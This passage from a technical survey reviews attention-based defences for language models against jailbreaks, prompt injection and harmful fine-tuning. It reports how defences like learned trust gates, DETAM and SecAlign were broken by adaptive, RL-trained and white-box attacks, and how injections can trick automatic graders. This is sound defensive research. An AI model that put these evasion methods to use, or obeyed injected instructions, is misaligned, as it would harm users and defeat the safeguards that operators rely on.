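Chen and colleagues used this approach in *LongGuard* to help guard models detect unsafe passages in long documents. They sharpened only the 1% to 10% of heads that most consistently picked out the unsafe text. The method needs labelled examples only once, to find these heads. The selection also excludes heads that attend mainly to attention sinks. Sharpening every head, as Hu and colleagues do, risks sending even more attention to a sink.

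The team's other method, chunking, splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words and has the guard model check each one separately. If the model flags any piece, the whole input counts as unsafe. Each piece contains less filler to draw the model's attention away from an unsafe passage, and the method needs no access to the model's internals.

For both methods, the software first runs the guard model normally. If the model finds nothing unsafe, the software usually runs it again with settings that depend on the input's length and whether the input is a prompt or an answer. The table gives averages over six guard models. F1 combines the share of unsafe samples that were flagged with the share of flagged samples that were unsafe. NINJA is an attack that hides a harmful instruction in a long, harmless text.

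| Measure | No mitigation | Sharpening | Chunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, unsafe samples in Wikipedia text | 64.9 | 76.4 | 82.0 |
| Many-shot jailbreaks caught | 73.6% | 79.8% | 100% |
| NINJA attacks caught | 65.0% | 75.2% | 81.3% |
| False alarms on safe samples in Wikipedia text | 16.9% | 21.9% | 29.4% |
| Tokens processed, relative to one normal run | 1 | 1.48–1.76 | 1.44–2.94 |

Across these tests and two sets of long answers, sharpening added an average of 12.6 points and chunking added 21.8. The gains varied widely between models. Sharpening added 28.1 points for NemotronGuardV2 but only 1.3 for PolyGuard, which already did well on long inputs.

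The second run can only add alarms, so neither method can lower the catch rate. Chunking scored perfectly on many-shot jailbreaks, but the many-shot and NINJA sets contain only attacks, so they can't measure false alarms. Using more chunks also creates more chances for a false alarm. With 64-word chunks and no second-run rule, the guard models wrongly flagged 75% of safe inputs at 32,000 words.

### Boosting chosen instructions

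If the defender knows which text matters, the software can increase attention to it. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version of this method, PASTA, in which the user marks the text to emphasise. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights on all other text by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. A marked request that had 19% of a head's attention would then get 96%.

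To choose the heads, the team steered each one separately on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks and kept those that ranked high on every task. This gave sets of 25 to 86 heads in LLaMA-7B. Steering all the heads worked less well. Average accuracy was 73.5% with worked examples in the prompt, 95.5% with PASTA, and 85.9% with PASTA when the team chose the heads without examples from the task being tested. The tasks involved formatting and using facts in the prompt, not safety.

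Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) proposed InstABoost in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. It adds a constant B to the attention score of every instruction token, which multiplies the token's unnormalised weight by e^B. It does this in all heads and layers, so there is no need to search for particular heads. In the earlier example of a planted sentence in an email, multiplying the weight of the user's request by 5 would raise its share from 37.5% back to 75%.

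Guardieiro and colleagues analyse the method with a simplified model in which attention selects if-then rules from the text. If m instruction rules and k competing rules apply, boosting multiplies the influence that competing text needs to override the instruction by

(m·e^B + k)/(m + k)

With a fivefold boost, competing text would need three times as much influence if there were one rule on each side, but only 1.04 times as much if there were 99 competing rules. In this model, a boost that works in a short prompt could offer almost no protection in a long one.

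Boosting attention to an instruction too much can make a model neglect the rest of the prompt. SpotLight, another method, increases attention until the instruction receives a set minimum share. In one test, Llama-3-8B was instructed to express sadness while answering questions. With SpotLight at a high setting, it expressed sadness but ignored a question asking it to define art. InstABoost made answers only slightly less relevant, even at high strength.

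The safety results give little reason to expect that boosting attention to a safety instruction will help. On 100 prompts that had previously led to toxic text, an instruction to be respectful prevented toxicity 64% of the time by itself and 62% of the time when InstABoost boosted attention to it.

### Raising attention to a harmful request

*DETAM* (Li, Jiang and Wei, 2025) prompts a language model to find the words that express the user's core intention, because a jailbreak defence can't rely on an attacker to mark the harmful request. It then raises attention to those words in certain heads while the target model writes the first few tokens of its answer. The method selects these heads by comparing how attention divides between the request and the jailbreak text when the model refuses with how it divides when the model complies.

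The size of the boost is unclear. The published formula takes the mask, which hides later tokens, and multiplies it by 5. That mask is normally zero for visible tokens, so multiplying it by 5 would change nothing. The working version presumably scales the attention weights or adds to the attention scores.

Across five kinds of jailbreak, including GCG, the average success rate fell from 46.0% to 1.2% in Llama-2-7B and from 81.8% to 4.0% in Vicuna-13B, as measured by a keyword search for refusals. When a language model judged the answers instead, the rates fell from 31.8% to 0.8% in Llama and from 61.6% to 2.2% in Vicuna. On jailbreaks based on tactics from real conversations, Vicuna still failed to refuse 26.5% of the time, down from 76.5%.

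This suggests that restoring attention to a harmful request restores refusal, and it comes closer to testing that than the long-context studies do. But the boost may push attention well above its normal level. With the defence on, Llama-2 refused 66.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which sound harmful, compared with 32.0% without it. Some of the protection may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse anything that looks suspicious.

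The choice of heads also seems to matter less than the boost itself. On one attack against Llama-3-8B, boosting randomly chosen heads cut the success rate from 96% to 22%, and boosting the heads chosen for Llama-2 cut it to 4%. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that the best heads depend on how strongly a defence changes them, and train a small controller to learn the heads and the strength together.

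### Does the defender need to know which text matters?

| Method | Heads changed | Who identifies the important text | Main measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking suppression | All | Nobody | Up to 2.2 points on AlpacaEval |
| Attention Sharpening | All | Nobody | 2.4 points on AlpacaEval, on average |
| LongGuard's sharpening | 1–10% | Nobody, once the heads are chosen | More false alarms and up to 1.76 times the tokens |
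| DETAM | Selected | A prompted language model | Twice as many false refusals on XSTest |
| PASTA | 25–86 of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 | The user | A search over about 4,000 examples |
| InstABoost | All | Whoever sets the instruction | Small loss of relevance at high strength |

Methods that need no marking rely on assumptions about attention scores that an attacker can try to break. Hijacking suppression relies on the strongest contributions coming from the attack, and LongGuard's sharpening relies on certain heads giving unsafe text higher scores than filler. For example, a suffix that spread its influence over many weaker contributions would leave less for hijacking suppression to remove.

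Marking avoids that guesswork, and it's easiest for indirect prompt injection, because the application can usually distinguish the user's message from text that came from a web page. In a jailbreak, the harmful request and the text meant to disguise it often arrive in the same message, so DETAM has to separate them automatically. A prompt that caused its language model to misidentify the user's intention could make DETAM boost attention to the wrong words.

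Boosting can also help an attacker who controls what counts as an instruction. Guardieiro and colleagues tested an instruction telling Llama-3-8B to answer harmful requests. The instruction alone never worked, but boosting it produced harmful answers in 59.4% of cases. An application that boosted the whole user message could therefore make jailbreaks easier. Boosting only the developer's system prompt would be safer if users can't insert text into it.

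Giving an instruction more attention may not make it work, even if it is correctly marked. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) studied injections that tell an automatic grader to give full marks. All three defensive instructions in one comparison reduced attention to the injection, but some worked much better than others, and the ones that attracted more attention weren't necessarily the most effective. The instruction's position and framing seemed to matter. For example, an instruction can influence how the model interprets the injected text only if it comes before the injection.

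Attention Sharpening is the only method in the table with reported results against an adaptive attack. Hu and colleagues ran new GCG searches against models that used sharpening. The average attack success rate across four models was 42% without sharpening, 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. At the lowest temperature, the rate fell most for Qwen2.5-7B, from 63% to 11%, and only from 11% to 9% for Llama-3.1-8B. That temperature also reduced the quality of ordinary answers. The searches used the standard GCG objective instead of one designed to exploit sharpening. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested hijacking suppression on existing GCG suffixes, Chen and colleagues used existing long-context attacks, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a limited set of jailbreaks.

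## Training attention to resist attacks

Training can find a separate setting for each attention head, whereas a boost set by hand either treats every head alike or requires a search for the right ones. Shilov and colleagues used this approach in *Heads of Security* to defend against indirect prompt injection, and tested it on two open models, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

### A learned gate in each head

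The application first labels every token as trusted, untrusted or template. The system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own output are trusted, and text from tools is untrusted. The template label is for chat template tokens, including the start marker that usually acts as an attention sink. A developer can change which text is trusted, for example by trusting one particular tool.

Each head has nine learned numbers, one for every pairing of the label of the token that is reading with the label of the token it reads. The relevant number, g, changes the attention score before softmax:

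new score = old score + log σ(g)

where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^−g), which always lies between 0 and 1. Like InstABoost's constant, the added term multiplies the token's unnormalised weight, here by σ(g). This multiplier is the gate. A gate near 1 leaves the token's weight almost unchanged, and a gate near 0 almost hides the token from that head.

Suppose a head gives equal weight to the user's request and to an instruction planted in an email. Gates of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text change the ratio of the weights from 1:1 to 1:0.1. The request's share rises from 50% to about 91% (1/1.1), and the planted instruction's share falls to about 9%.

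Only the ratios between gates matter. Halving every gate in a head would change nothing, because softmax divides by the total. If all the tokens in an input had the same label, Llama would process it exactly as if the gates weren't there. (GPT-OSS has a built-in attention sink with its own gates, so this isn't strictly true of GPT-OSS after training.)

An attacker can't forge a label by writing text, because the software attaches labels outside the text. But the attacker can still offset a gate. A gate of 0.1 has the same effect as lowering the planted instruction's score by 2.3, so wording that scores 2.3 higher restores the lost attention in that head. Doing this in many heads at once is harder, because each head has its own gates.

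### Training the gates

Shilov and colleagues froze the original model and trained only the gates. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads, they trained nine parameters per head, or 46,080 in total. In GPT-OSS-20B they trained 18,432, including the gates for its attention sink. SecAlign, the main rival defence, trains 349 million parameters on the same Llama model and 38 million on GPT-OSS.

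Developers train the gates with the preference method that *SecAlign* (2024) introduced and *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) improved. To build each training example, the developer takes an instruction and the data it applies to, then inserts a second instruction from the same dataset at a random position in the data. Before this training, the model writes two responses, one to the original instruction without the injection and one to the inserted instruction. The first is the preferred response and the second is the rejected one, so nobody has to write or rate responses.

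Training uses Direct Preference Optimization, which minimises

−log σ(β [log(P(preferred)/P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected)/P₀(rejected))])

Here P is the probability that the model in training gives a response to the prompt with the injection, P₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as the model in training favours the preferred response more strongly than the frozen copy does. The loss doesn't fix the direction in which any gate moves, so training can increase a head's attention to untrusted text if that lowers the loss.

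### Attacks that adapt to the gates

Standard injections were too weak to test GPT-OSS-20B, failing on all 100 tasks taken from InjecAgent even without a defence. Shilov and colleagues therefore used RL-Hammer, which trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning to write injections that work on a particular target. The test is black-box because the attacker learns only from the target's responses. The team also tried each attacker on the other targets. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attacker in each case.

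| Model | Undefended | SecAlign | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The highest rate against GPT-5.6-Luna, a closed OpenAI model, was 36%.

These differences are large, but the strongest attacker against the gates had trained on SecAlign. Attackers that trained on the gated models succeeded on 3.2% of training attempts against GPT-OSS and on none against Llama, so they received almost no reward to learn from. The low success rate may therefore partly reflect how little the attackers learned, rather than an absence of injections that work.

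Results with GPT-OSS at a lower reasoning effort support this concern. An attacker succeeded on 40% of training attempts against the gates and then on 36% of new tasks. At the same setting, the strongest attackers reached 82% against SecAlign and 100% against the undefended model. The gates still helped a lot, but 10% isn't an upper limit.

In the white-box test, the attacker had access to the gates as well as the model. Shilov and colleagues started with Claudini, an existing attack that uses a model's internal values to search for a suffix, and had an AI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, revise it over 50 rounds specifically to break the gated GPT-OSS. With the full computing budget, the resulting attack found a working suffix for 90% of InjecAgent tasks against the gated model, 95% against the undefended model and 100% against SecAlign.

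An attacker needed about three times as much compute to reach a 50% success rate against the gates as against either alternative (3.2 to 3.6 times on InjecAgent and 2.6 to 2.7 times on AgentDojo). The extra compute would matter to someone attacking thousands of users separately, but not much to someone with one valuable target. Before the revisions, the attack had broken only 2% of the InjecAgent tasks against the gates.

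On Llama, the team had the resources to run only 20 white-box examples. The attack succeeded on 12 against the undefended model, 6 against SecAlign and 7 against the gates, so there is no evidence that the gates beat SecAlign in that setting.

### What the gates cost

The table compares versions of Llama-3.3-70B on three agent benchmarks with fixed attacks. AgentDyn is a set of shopping, coding and daily-life tasks, and WASP tests agents that browse the web. Task completion is measured without an attack.

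| Benchmark | Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tasks completed | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| AgentDojo | ASR | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDyn | Tasks completed | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| AgentDyn | ASR | 18.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| WASP | Tasks completed | 66.5% | 62.7% | 62.2% |
| WASP | ASR | 7.6% | 2.4% | 1.4% |

On AgentDyn, the gated model completed little more than half as many tasks as the undefended one, while SecAlign's version completed more. Few operators would accept that loss to cut ASR from 5.4% with SecAlign to 1.4%. Shilov and colleagues note that some tasks require an agent to follow instructions in outside material, such as the steps for installing a program. A defence that separates instructions from data would interfere with those tasks, which may partly explain the loss.

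The loss in task completion also depends on how strongly the gates are trained. The team trained four versions of the gates for GPT-OSS. Undefended, the model completed 58.3% of AgentDyn tasks. With the most mildly trained gates, it completed 55.0% and the ASR was 8.9%. With the most strongly trained gates, it completed 41.7% and the ASR was 0.9%. The main GPT-OSS results use the most strongly trained gates, so the 10% ASR in the black-box test shouldn't be paired with the task completion of a milder version.

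The gates barely reduced accuracy on ordinary question answering, but SecAlign sometimes reduced it a lot. With five worked examples in the prompt, Llama scored 56.3% without either defence on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. It scored 54.8% with gates and 16.1% with SecAlign, which often made it answer one of the examples instead of the final question. Putting each example in a separate turn of the conversation raised SecAlign's score to 54.0%, so the prompt format caused most of the drop.

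Part of the gates' advantage in these tests comes from their design. All the content was trusted, so in Llama only a difference between the trusted and template gates could have any effect. The tests are good evidence that an operator can use the gated model for ordinary questions, but they provide little evidence of how well it understands untrusted text.

Another test measured that more directly by having the model summarise emails and flag any injected instructions it found. The undefended GPT-OSS flagged 11.0% of injections and the gated version only 3.1%. With gating, an operator who wants users to be told about attacks, as well as protected from them, would lose most of the few warnings the undefended model gives.

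### Heads that learned to read untrusted text more

Most of the learned gates shift attention from untrusted text to trusted text, but some shift it the other way. Shilov and colleagues suspected that the heads with this second kind of gate help the model notice injections. To test this, they switched off one group of gates at a time and repeated the email task.

| Gates in use | Injections flagged | Injections obeyed |
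|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 0.86% |
| Only those that reduce attention to untrusted text | 3.6% | 0.31% |
| Only those that increase it | 28.2% | 0.32% |
| All | 3.1% | 0.37% |

The increase to 28.2% supports their explanation. A model has to read an injection to report it, and it reported far more injections when some heads attended more to untrusted text. With all the gates on, the larger group of gates that reduce attention to that text evidently cancels this benefit.

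The last column is more surprising, because the gates that increase attention to untrusted text reduced obedience about as much as the gates that decrease it. All these rates are below 1%, so this is weak evidence, and stronger attacks might separate the two groups. But if the result held up, it would mean that a model can resist injections by increasing attention to them in the right heads, as well as by decreasing it.

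The team also tested whether the gates need to differ between heads. They removed the learned gates from GPT-OSS and multiplied the weight of untrusted text by the same hand-set factor in every head. The table gives task completion under attack, followed by ASR.

| Setting | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 53.6%, 23.8% | 47.3%, 38.2% |
| Untrusted weight × 0.24 | 60.8%, 11.1% | 50.5%, 24.3% |
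| Untrusted weight × 0.09 | 50.8%, 1.5% | 31.6%, 5.0% |
| Untrusted weight × 0.04 | 22.6%, below 0.4% | 2.7%, below 0.4% |
| Learned gates, mildest training | 64.6%, 3.4% | 50.2%, 8.9% |
| Learned gates, strongest training | 59.6%, 1.1% | 38.8%, 0.9% |

One hand-set factor cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo by more than half, without any training. Nothing else about the model changed, so this is good evidence that attention to untrusted text helps cause these failures. The milder factor also raised task completion, presumably because fewer injections diverted the agent from its task.

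Stronger uniform suppression stopped nearly all attacks but also stopped the agent from using its tools' output. Learned gates gave a much better trade-off. On AgentDyn, the agent completed as many tasks with the mildest gates as with uniform suppression at a factor of 0.24, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 8.9% instead of 24.3%. The benefit therefore comes from choosing which heads can attend to untrusted text, as well as from reducing attention to it overall.

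### Spreading refusal over more heads

Gates can't stop a jailbreak that the user types, because the user's messages are trusted. Huang and colleagues found that refusal depends heavily on a small share of attention heads, and tried to reduce this dependence by training the model to refuse with many heads missing.

Their method, attention head-level dropout, switches off each head with a probability of 0.5 during training and doubles the output of the rest to keep the average size the same. If refusal depended on eight particular heads, all eight would be active in one of every 256 training steps on average, so the model has to learn to refuse with whichever heads remain. Dropout applies in every layer, so the developer doesn't need to know which heads matter.

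The training data consisted of 256 harmful instructions and a set of ordinary ones, each with the original model's own response. The objective was

0.2 × (loss on harmful instructions, with dropout) + 0.8 × (loss on ordinary instructions, without dropout)

where the loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the original response. The second part keeps the model's ordinary answers close to what they were.

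Huang and colleagues tested the method against two versions of AutoDAN, a GCG variant called SI-GCG and a random-search attack called Adaptive. Training reduced the rate at which these attacks produced harmful answers in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen from between 38% and 100% to between 0% and 2%. Qwen-2 was harder to protect, and one version of AutoDAN still succeeded 21% of the time. Scores on general benchmarks changed little. Llama-3's refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound harmful fell slightly, from 62.6% to 60.2%, so the gain doesn't come from refusing everything suspicious.

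When the team masked heads one after another in the trained models, harmful answers increased much more gradually than before, so dropout spread refusal across more heads. It's less clear that this is why the jailbreaks failed, because the main comparison is with the original models, which lacked the extra training on harmful instructions. A model that received the same training without dropout would show how much dropout contributed.

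Dropout also prepares a model for missing heads, but attacks may misdirect heads, as Srivastava and Panda did. Despite its name, the Adaptive attack wasn't designed for models with this training. A harder test would be to search for prompts that redirect many heads at once in the retrained model.

### Penalising a pattern of sink attention

*Surgery* deals with an attack on training. Some companies fine-tune models for customers, using examples the customers upload. If some examples contain harmful answers, the model can lose its tendency to refuse. The company may be unable to identify these examples, but it controls the training, so it can add a penalty that makes harmful behaviour harder to learn.

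The penalty uses attention sinks. For each head, the method finds the average attention that other tokens give to the sink. It measures this for harmful requests with harmful answers and for harmful requests with refusals, using examples that the company already has. The difference is the head's sink divergence:

d = sink attention with harmful answers − sink attention with refusals

A head that gives its sink 60% of its attention in the first case and 50% in the second has a divergence of 0.10. Training then minimises

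loss on the customer's examples + λ × average of max(0, d) over all heads

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The head in the example would add to the loss, while one with the two percentages reversed would add nothing.

The main experiment fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest school mathematics problems. The model gave unsafe answers to 27.6% of harmful test requests after ordinary fine-tuning, 14.8% with the best of six other defences and 8.9% with the penalty. It solved 68.5% of the mathematics problems with the penalty, compared with 64.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B showed similar reductions in unsafe answers.

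The explanation is less convincing than these results. As the harmful share of the training data rose from zero to half, the number of heads with a positive divergence rose only from 553 to 580 out of 1,024. The paper also contradicts itself on the effect of disabling those heads. It says at one point in the main text that harmfulness increases, but in the figure caption and the rest of its argument that harmfulness decreases.

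A control experiment raises another doubt by replacing the sink penalty with a penalty on the size of each head's internal activations. The two measures classified about half the heads differently, yet the best setting of the activation penalty reduced unsafe answers in Llama to 9.4%, close to the sink penalty's 8.9%. In Gemma, the sink penalty did better on safety (8.2% against 11.6%) but worse on mathematics (77.1% against 81.0%). If penalties on such different sets of heads work about equally well, sink attention probably isn't the special cause of harmful learning.

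The penalty also helped when the customer's data contained nothing harmful, reducing unsafe answers from 15.1% to 5.5%. It may work partly as extra safety training, since it makes the model process refusals and harmful answers differently at every step. The attack tests varied the number of examples and the share that were harmful, but not the design of the harmful examples. An attacker who knew about the penalty might choose examples that teach harmful behaviour without producing a positive divergence.

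### Training weights, embeddings or the last tokens

SecAlign trains a model on preferences, changing its weights more broadly, and identifies untrusted text through markers in the prompt. On Llama-3-8B, its first version cut the success rate of the strongest injection its developers tested to 8% without harming the model's usefulness. In the later audit, Yang and colleagues broke SecAlign with attacks that still shifted attention to the injection, so preference training alone doesn't stop attacks from redirecting attention.

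*ASIDE* (2025) acts at the model's input. The developer labels text as instruction or data, and the software rotates the initial vector of every data token by 90 degrees, so the same word enters the model as a different vector depending on its label. In a test of eight angles on Qwen3-8B, 90 degrees separated instructions from data best. Like the gates, this method uses a label that an attacker's text can't change.

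In the *Heads of Security* tests, ASIDE worked badly for agents. The ASIDE version of GPT-OSS completed 9 of 95 AgentDojo tasks, and in 79 of the 95 it never got a result from a tool. In one case, it output a message that it was fetching the user's to-do list and then stopped. Shilov and colleagues had to adapt ASIDE to a reasoning model, so the original design might score better, although they tried several versions and chose the best.

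Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained the model's internal state at the template tokens just before the answer. Each training pair contains a clean prompt and an altered version, either with an injection added or with a harmful request rewritten as a jailbreak. The loss is

Σ ‖state with altered prompt − original model's state with clean prompt‖²

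summed over every layer and the template tokens that both prompts share, usually about six. The attack can influence those tokens only through attention, so training them to stay the same removes its effect there without specifying which heads should change. The method doesn't need trust labels, which makes it usable against jailbreaks.

The defence resisted jailbreaks better than injections. Shah and colleagues trained attackers by reinforcement learning against five defended reasoning models and gave them many attempts at each request. Jailbreaks succeeded on 0% or 1% of requests for three of the models, 14% for Qwen3-1.7B and 33% for Gemma-4-E4B, compared with 88% to 100% without the defence. Injections succeeded within eight attempts in 37% of cases for GPT-OSS-20B, 59% for Qwen3-8B and 96% for Gemma-4-E4B.

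With the method, fixed injections against Qwen3-8B succeeded 0.7% to 2.7% of the time across three benchmarks, compared with 21% to 57% with SecAlign. SecAlign wasn't designed for reasoning models, so the comparison puts it at a disadvantage. The largest drop in capability was in GPT-OSS, whose MMLU score fell from 83.1% to 74.9% after injection training. Shah and colleagues didn't test white-box attacks or agents that use tools.

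The defended models still refused at least 98% of these jailbreaks when their reasoning was replaced with reasoning in which the undefended model had decided to comply. By contrast, models trained to reproduce whole safe responses, including the reasoning, often followed the planted reasoning and complied. The information in the template tokens before the reasoning starts can therefore determine the answer, even when the reasoning favours complying.

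### Attention, few parameters or a trusted label?

The learned gates differ from SecAlign in at least three ways. They act on attention, they have thousands of times fewer parameters, and they receive the trust label directly in every layer. Any of these differences could explain the gates' advantage.

ASIDE also receives the label, so the label alone isn't enough. Heavy retraining doesn't explain ASIDE's trouble with tools either. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS on ASIDE's ordinary training data with a small set of added parameters, it completed 64.2% of AgentDojo tasks without the rotation and 8.4% with it. Changing the vectors at the input seems to make tool outputs and tool use harder for the model, whereas gates leave each token's initial vector unchanged and let some heads keep reading it normally.

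The gates probably preserve ordinary abilities because they have few parameters. Both defences were trained on the same single-turn examples, and SecAlign learned behaviours that failed in other formats. The gates have much less capacity to learn such behaviours. Shilov and colleagues make this argument, and add that more varied training data might fix SecAlign's failures. But the small number of parameters doesn't by itself explain why injections fail.

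The uniform-suppression test is the best evidence that attention matters, because it reduced attacks without any trained parameters. But it still combined attention with the label, and it couldn't show whether the model was safer because it copied less from the injection or because it attended more to the request.

The gates also changed how the model represented the injected text. Using Ye and colleagues' role probes, the team found that injections in tool outputs resembled user messages less in the gated GPT-OSS. Since only the gates had changed, attention must influence how the model represents a token's role. However, tokens labelled untrusted go through different gates, which could itself leave a trace that a probe can detect. The probe results therefore don't establish that reduced role confusion stopped the attacks.

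Two more versions of the defence would help separate the explanations. The first would apply the learned gates after softmax, like the modified knockout described earlier, so that the request gained no attention. If it worked equally well, the defence wouldn't need to restore attention to the request. The second would freeze the model and train a similar number of parameters outside attention, such as one vector per label added to the tokens in several layers. If it matched the gates under the same attacks, the advantage would come from the label and the small number of parameters rather than from changing attention.

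## Testing whether an attention-based defence works

A defence can do well in its designers' tests without working for the reason they give, and it may stop working once attackers know about it. Some of these problems take little effort to find, so it makes sense to check the measurements before running more demanding attacks.

### Reading the right tokens

An attention detector needs the exact positions where the user's instruction and the outside data begin and end. Kawasaki and Lee found that Attention Tracker's original code got these positions wrong. For most models, the chat template put a start marker at the front of the prompt, and the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) then added another. This shifted every later token by one position, but the code still used the old positions. The code also counted an extra marker when it measured the instruction and the data,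 so it measured each as one token too long.

Misplacing the boundary by one token can change the focus score a lot if that token is an attention sink. In the earlier example, a head gave 12% of its attention to the request and 28% to an email with a planted instruction, for a focus score of 0.30. Suppose the misplaced boundary counts a line break as part of the request, and the line break receives 30% of the head's attention. The score rises to 42/70, or 0.60, and the detector misses the attack. Turning the selected tokens back into text and reading them would reveal this kind of error.

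Software also limits what researchers can measure. To record all the attention weights, they must give up fast attention software and store a value for every pair of tokens in every head. Qwen2-1.5B has 336 heads, so a 2,048-token prompt produces about 1.4 billion values, and a prompt 16 times as long produces 256 times as many.

Memory limits restricted Kawasaki and Lee's agent tests to AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, which left them with 51 examples. Attention detectors most need testing on long tool outputs, but recording attention also takes the most memory on those outputs.

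### Changing attention and nothing else

Two papers from 2019 disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Attention is not Explanation*, by Jain and Wallace, found that in older recurrent networks with an attention layer, very different weights could often produce almost the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation*, by Wiegreffe and Pinter, replied that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each example, so a trained model might never produce them. It also argued that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation.

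A defender can avoid much of this dispute. Imposing different attention weights on the same text must change whether the attack succeeds, but the weights don't have to be the only possible explanation of an answer. Jain and Wallace came close to the right experiment when they replaced the weights, though this is harder to do in a language model, where hundreds of heads feed into one another.

Observing attention without changing it can mislead. *Important You should give me full credits!*, the study of injections against automatic graders, compared three defensive instructions in Qwen3-4B and measured the attention to each sentence, averaged over all heads and layers.

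| Defensive instruction | Position | Attention to the defence | Attention to the injection | Fall in attention to the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the student's text as data | Before the answer | 0.073 | 0.0095 | 54.5% |
| Check for adversarial content | After the answer | 0.071 | 0.0151 | About 28% |
| Final rule about grading | After the answer | 0.090 | 0.0143 | About 32% |

The defensive instruction that received the most attention reduced attention to the injection much less than the one placed before the answer. A defender who chose the instruction that received the most attention would therefore have picked the wrong one, at least as measured by the reduction in attention to the injection.

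But the measure is itself a kind of attention, and the comparison doesn't include grades for each instruction, so it can't show which one prevented the most undeserved marks. The study's other results show why grades matter. In Qwen3-4B, defensive instructions cut the average success rate of handwritten injections from about 60% to 23%. They made almost no difference to an attack that used many fake examples of generous grading, whose success rate only fell from about 85% to 84%.

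Shilov and colleagues came closer to the right test for prompt injection when they reduced attention to untrusted text by the same factor in every head. Any large disturbance might stop an attack, so a stricter test would also change attention elsewhere equally strongly, as Xiang did when boosting attention to a system prompt.

### Ruling out shortcuts

Attacked prompts often differ from harmless ones in ways unrelated to malicious content, and a detector may learn those differences instead. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied this problem in an agent that operates websites from screenshots and text. They trained linear classifiers on the internal states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and one detected malicious banners on screenshots with an AUROC of 0.998.

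They then replaced the banner's words with gibberish of the same length, keeping its position, font and colour. The classifier also detected the gibberish banners and couldn't reliably distinguish them from the malicious ones. It may have learned mainly to detect whether a banner was present. However, with only 20 banners of each kind, the test can't rule out a moderate ability to tell them apart.

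For injections in text, the classifiers had AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771. A simple model scored 1.000 using only four numbers: the step in the task, the total number of steps, the prompt's length, and the difference in length from the clean version of the same prompt. The last number is enough to identify the attacks, because it is zero for every clean prompt and positive for every attacked one. No real operator would have a clean copy to compare with. The result shows that a model can pass the test without reading the text, but it does not show that the classifiers used length. They would have scored higher if they had used it perfectly.

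One of the datasets used to test attention detectors has a similar problem. Kawasaki and Lee made harmless versions of 272 attack emails by having a language model delete the injections without filling the gaps, so the harmless emails are generally shorter. Since extra text lowers the focus score regardless of its content, Attention Tracker's average AUROC of 0.89 on these emails may partly reflect this difference in length. A better control would replace each injection with harmless text of the same length in the same position.

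Detectors can also learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so a classifier could often label a prompt correctly by recognising its source. The AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing.

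That is still much better than guessing, but the classifier ranks 8.8% of attack–harmless pairs in the wrong order, up from 0.4%, a 22-fold increase. Standard remedies, such as giving some prompts more weight in training, didn't close the gap. Attention detectors, which also transferred poorly to agents, need the same test.

Using one template for attacks and harmless prompts removes another shortcut. Gupta and Tembey did this in their comparison of five detectors, but they warn that their template marks the boundary between the task and the outside text more clearly than an agent's records might. Tests should therefore use several templates, including some the detector never saw in training.

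### Attacks designed against the defence

A defence that passes all these tests may still fail against an attack designed to defeat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used large computing budgets to attack 12 published defences, adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The table shows some of the results.

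| Defence | How it works | Highest reported success of an automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's task | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model's internal states to interrupt harmful answers | 100% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to detect injections | 71% |
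| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

These rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. None of the 12 changes attention weights directly, but the failure of prompt sandwiching is relevant to defences that do. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request, which should increase the attention the request receives. One successful attack got around this by presenting the malicious action as a necessary step in the user's task. If the model treats the action as necessary, attending more closely to the user's request may not help, and could make the model more likely to carry it out.

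Automated attacks can also miss weaknesses that people find. More than 500 people took part in a contest to break the defences. On a selected subset of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every case. The comparison favours people because only one of many participants had to succeed, but a real system may also have many attackers.

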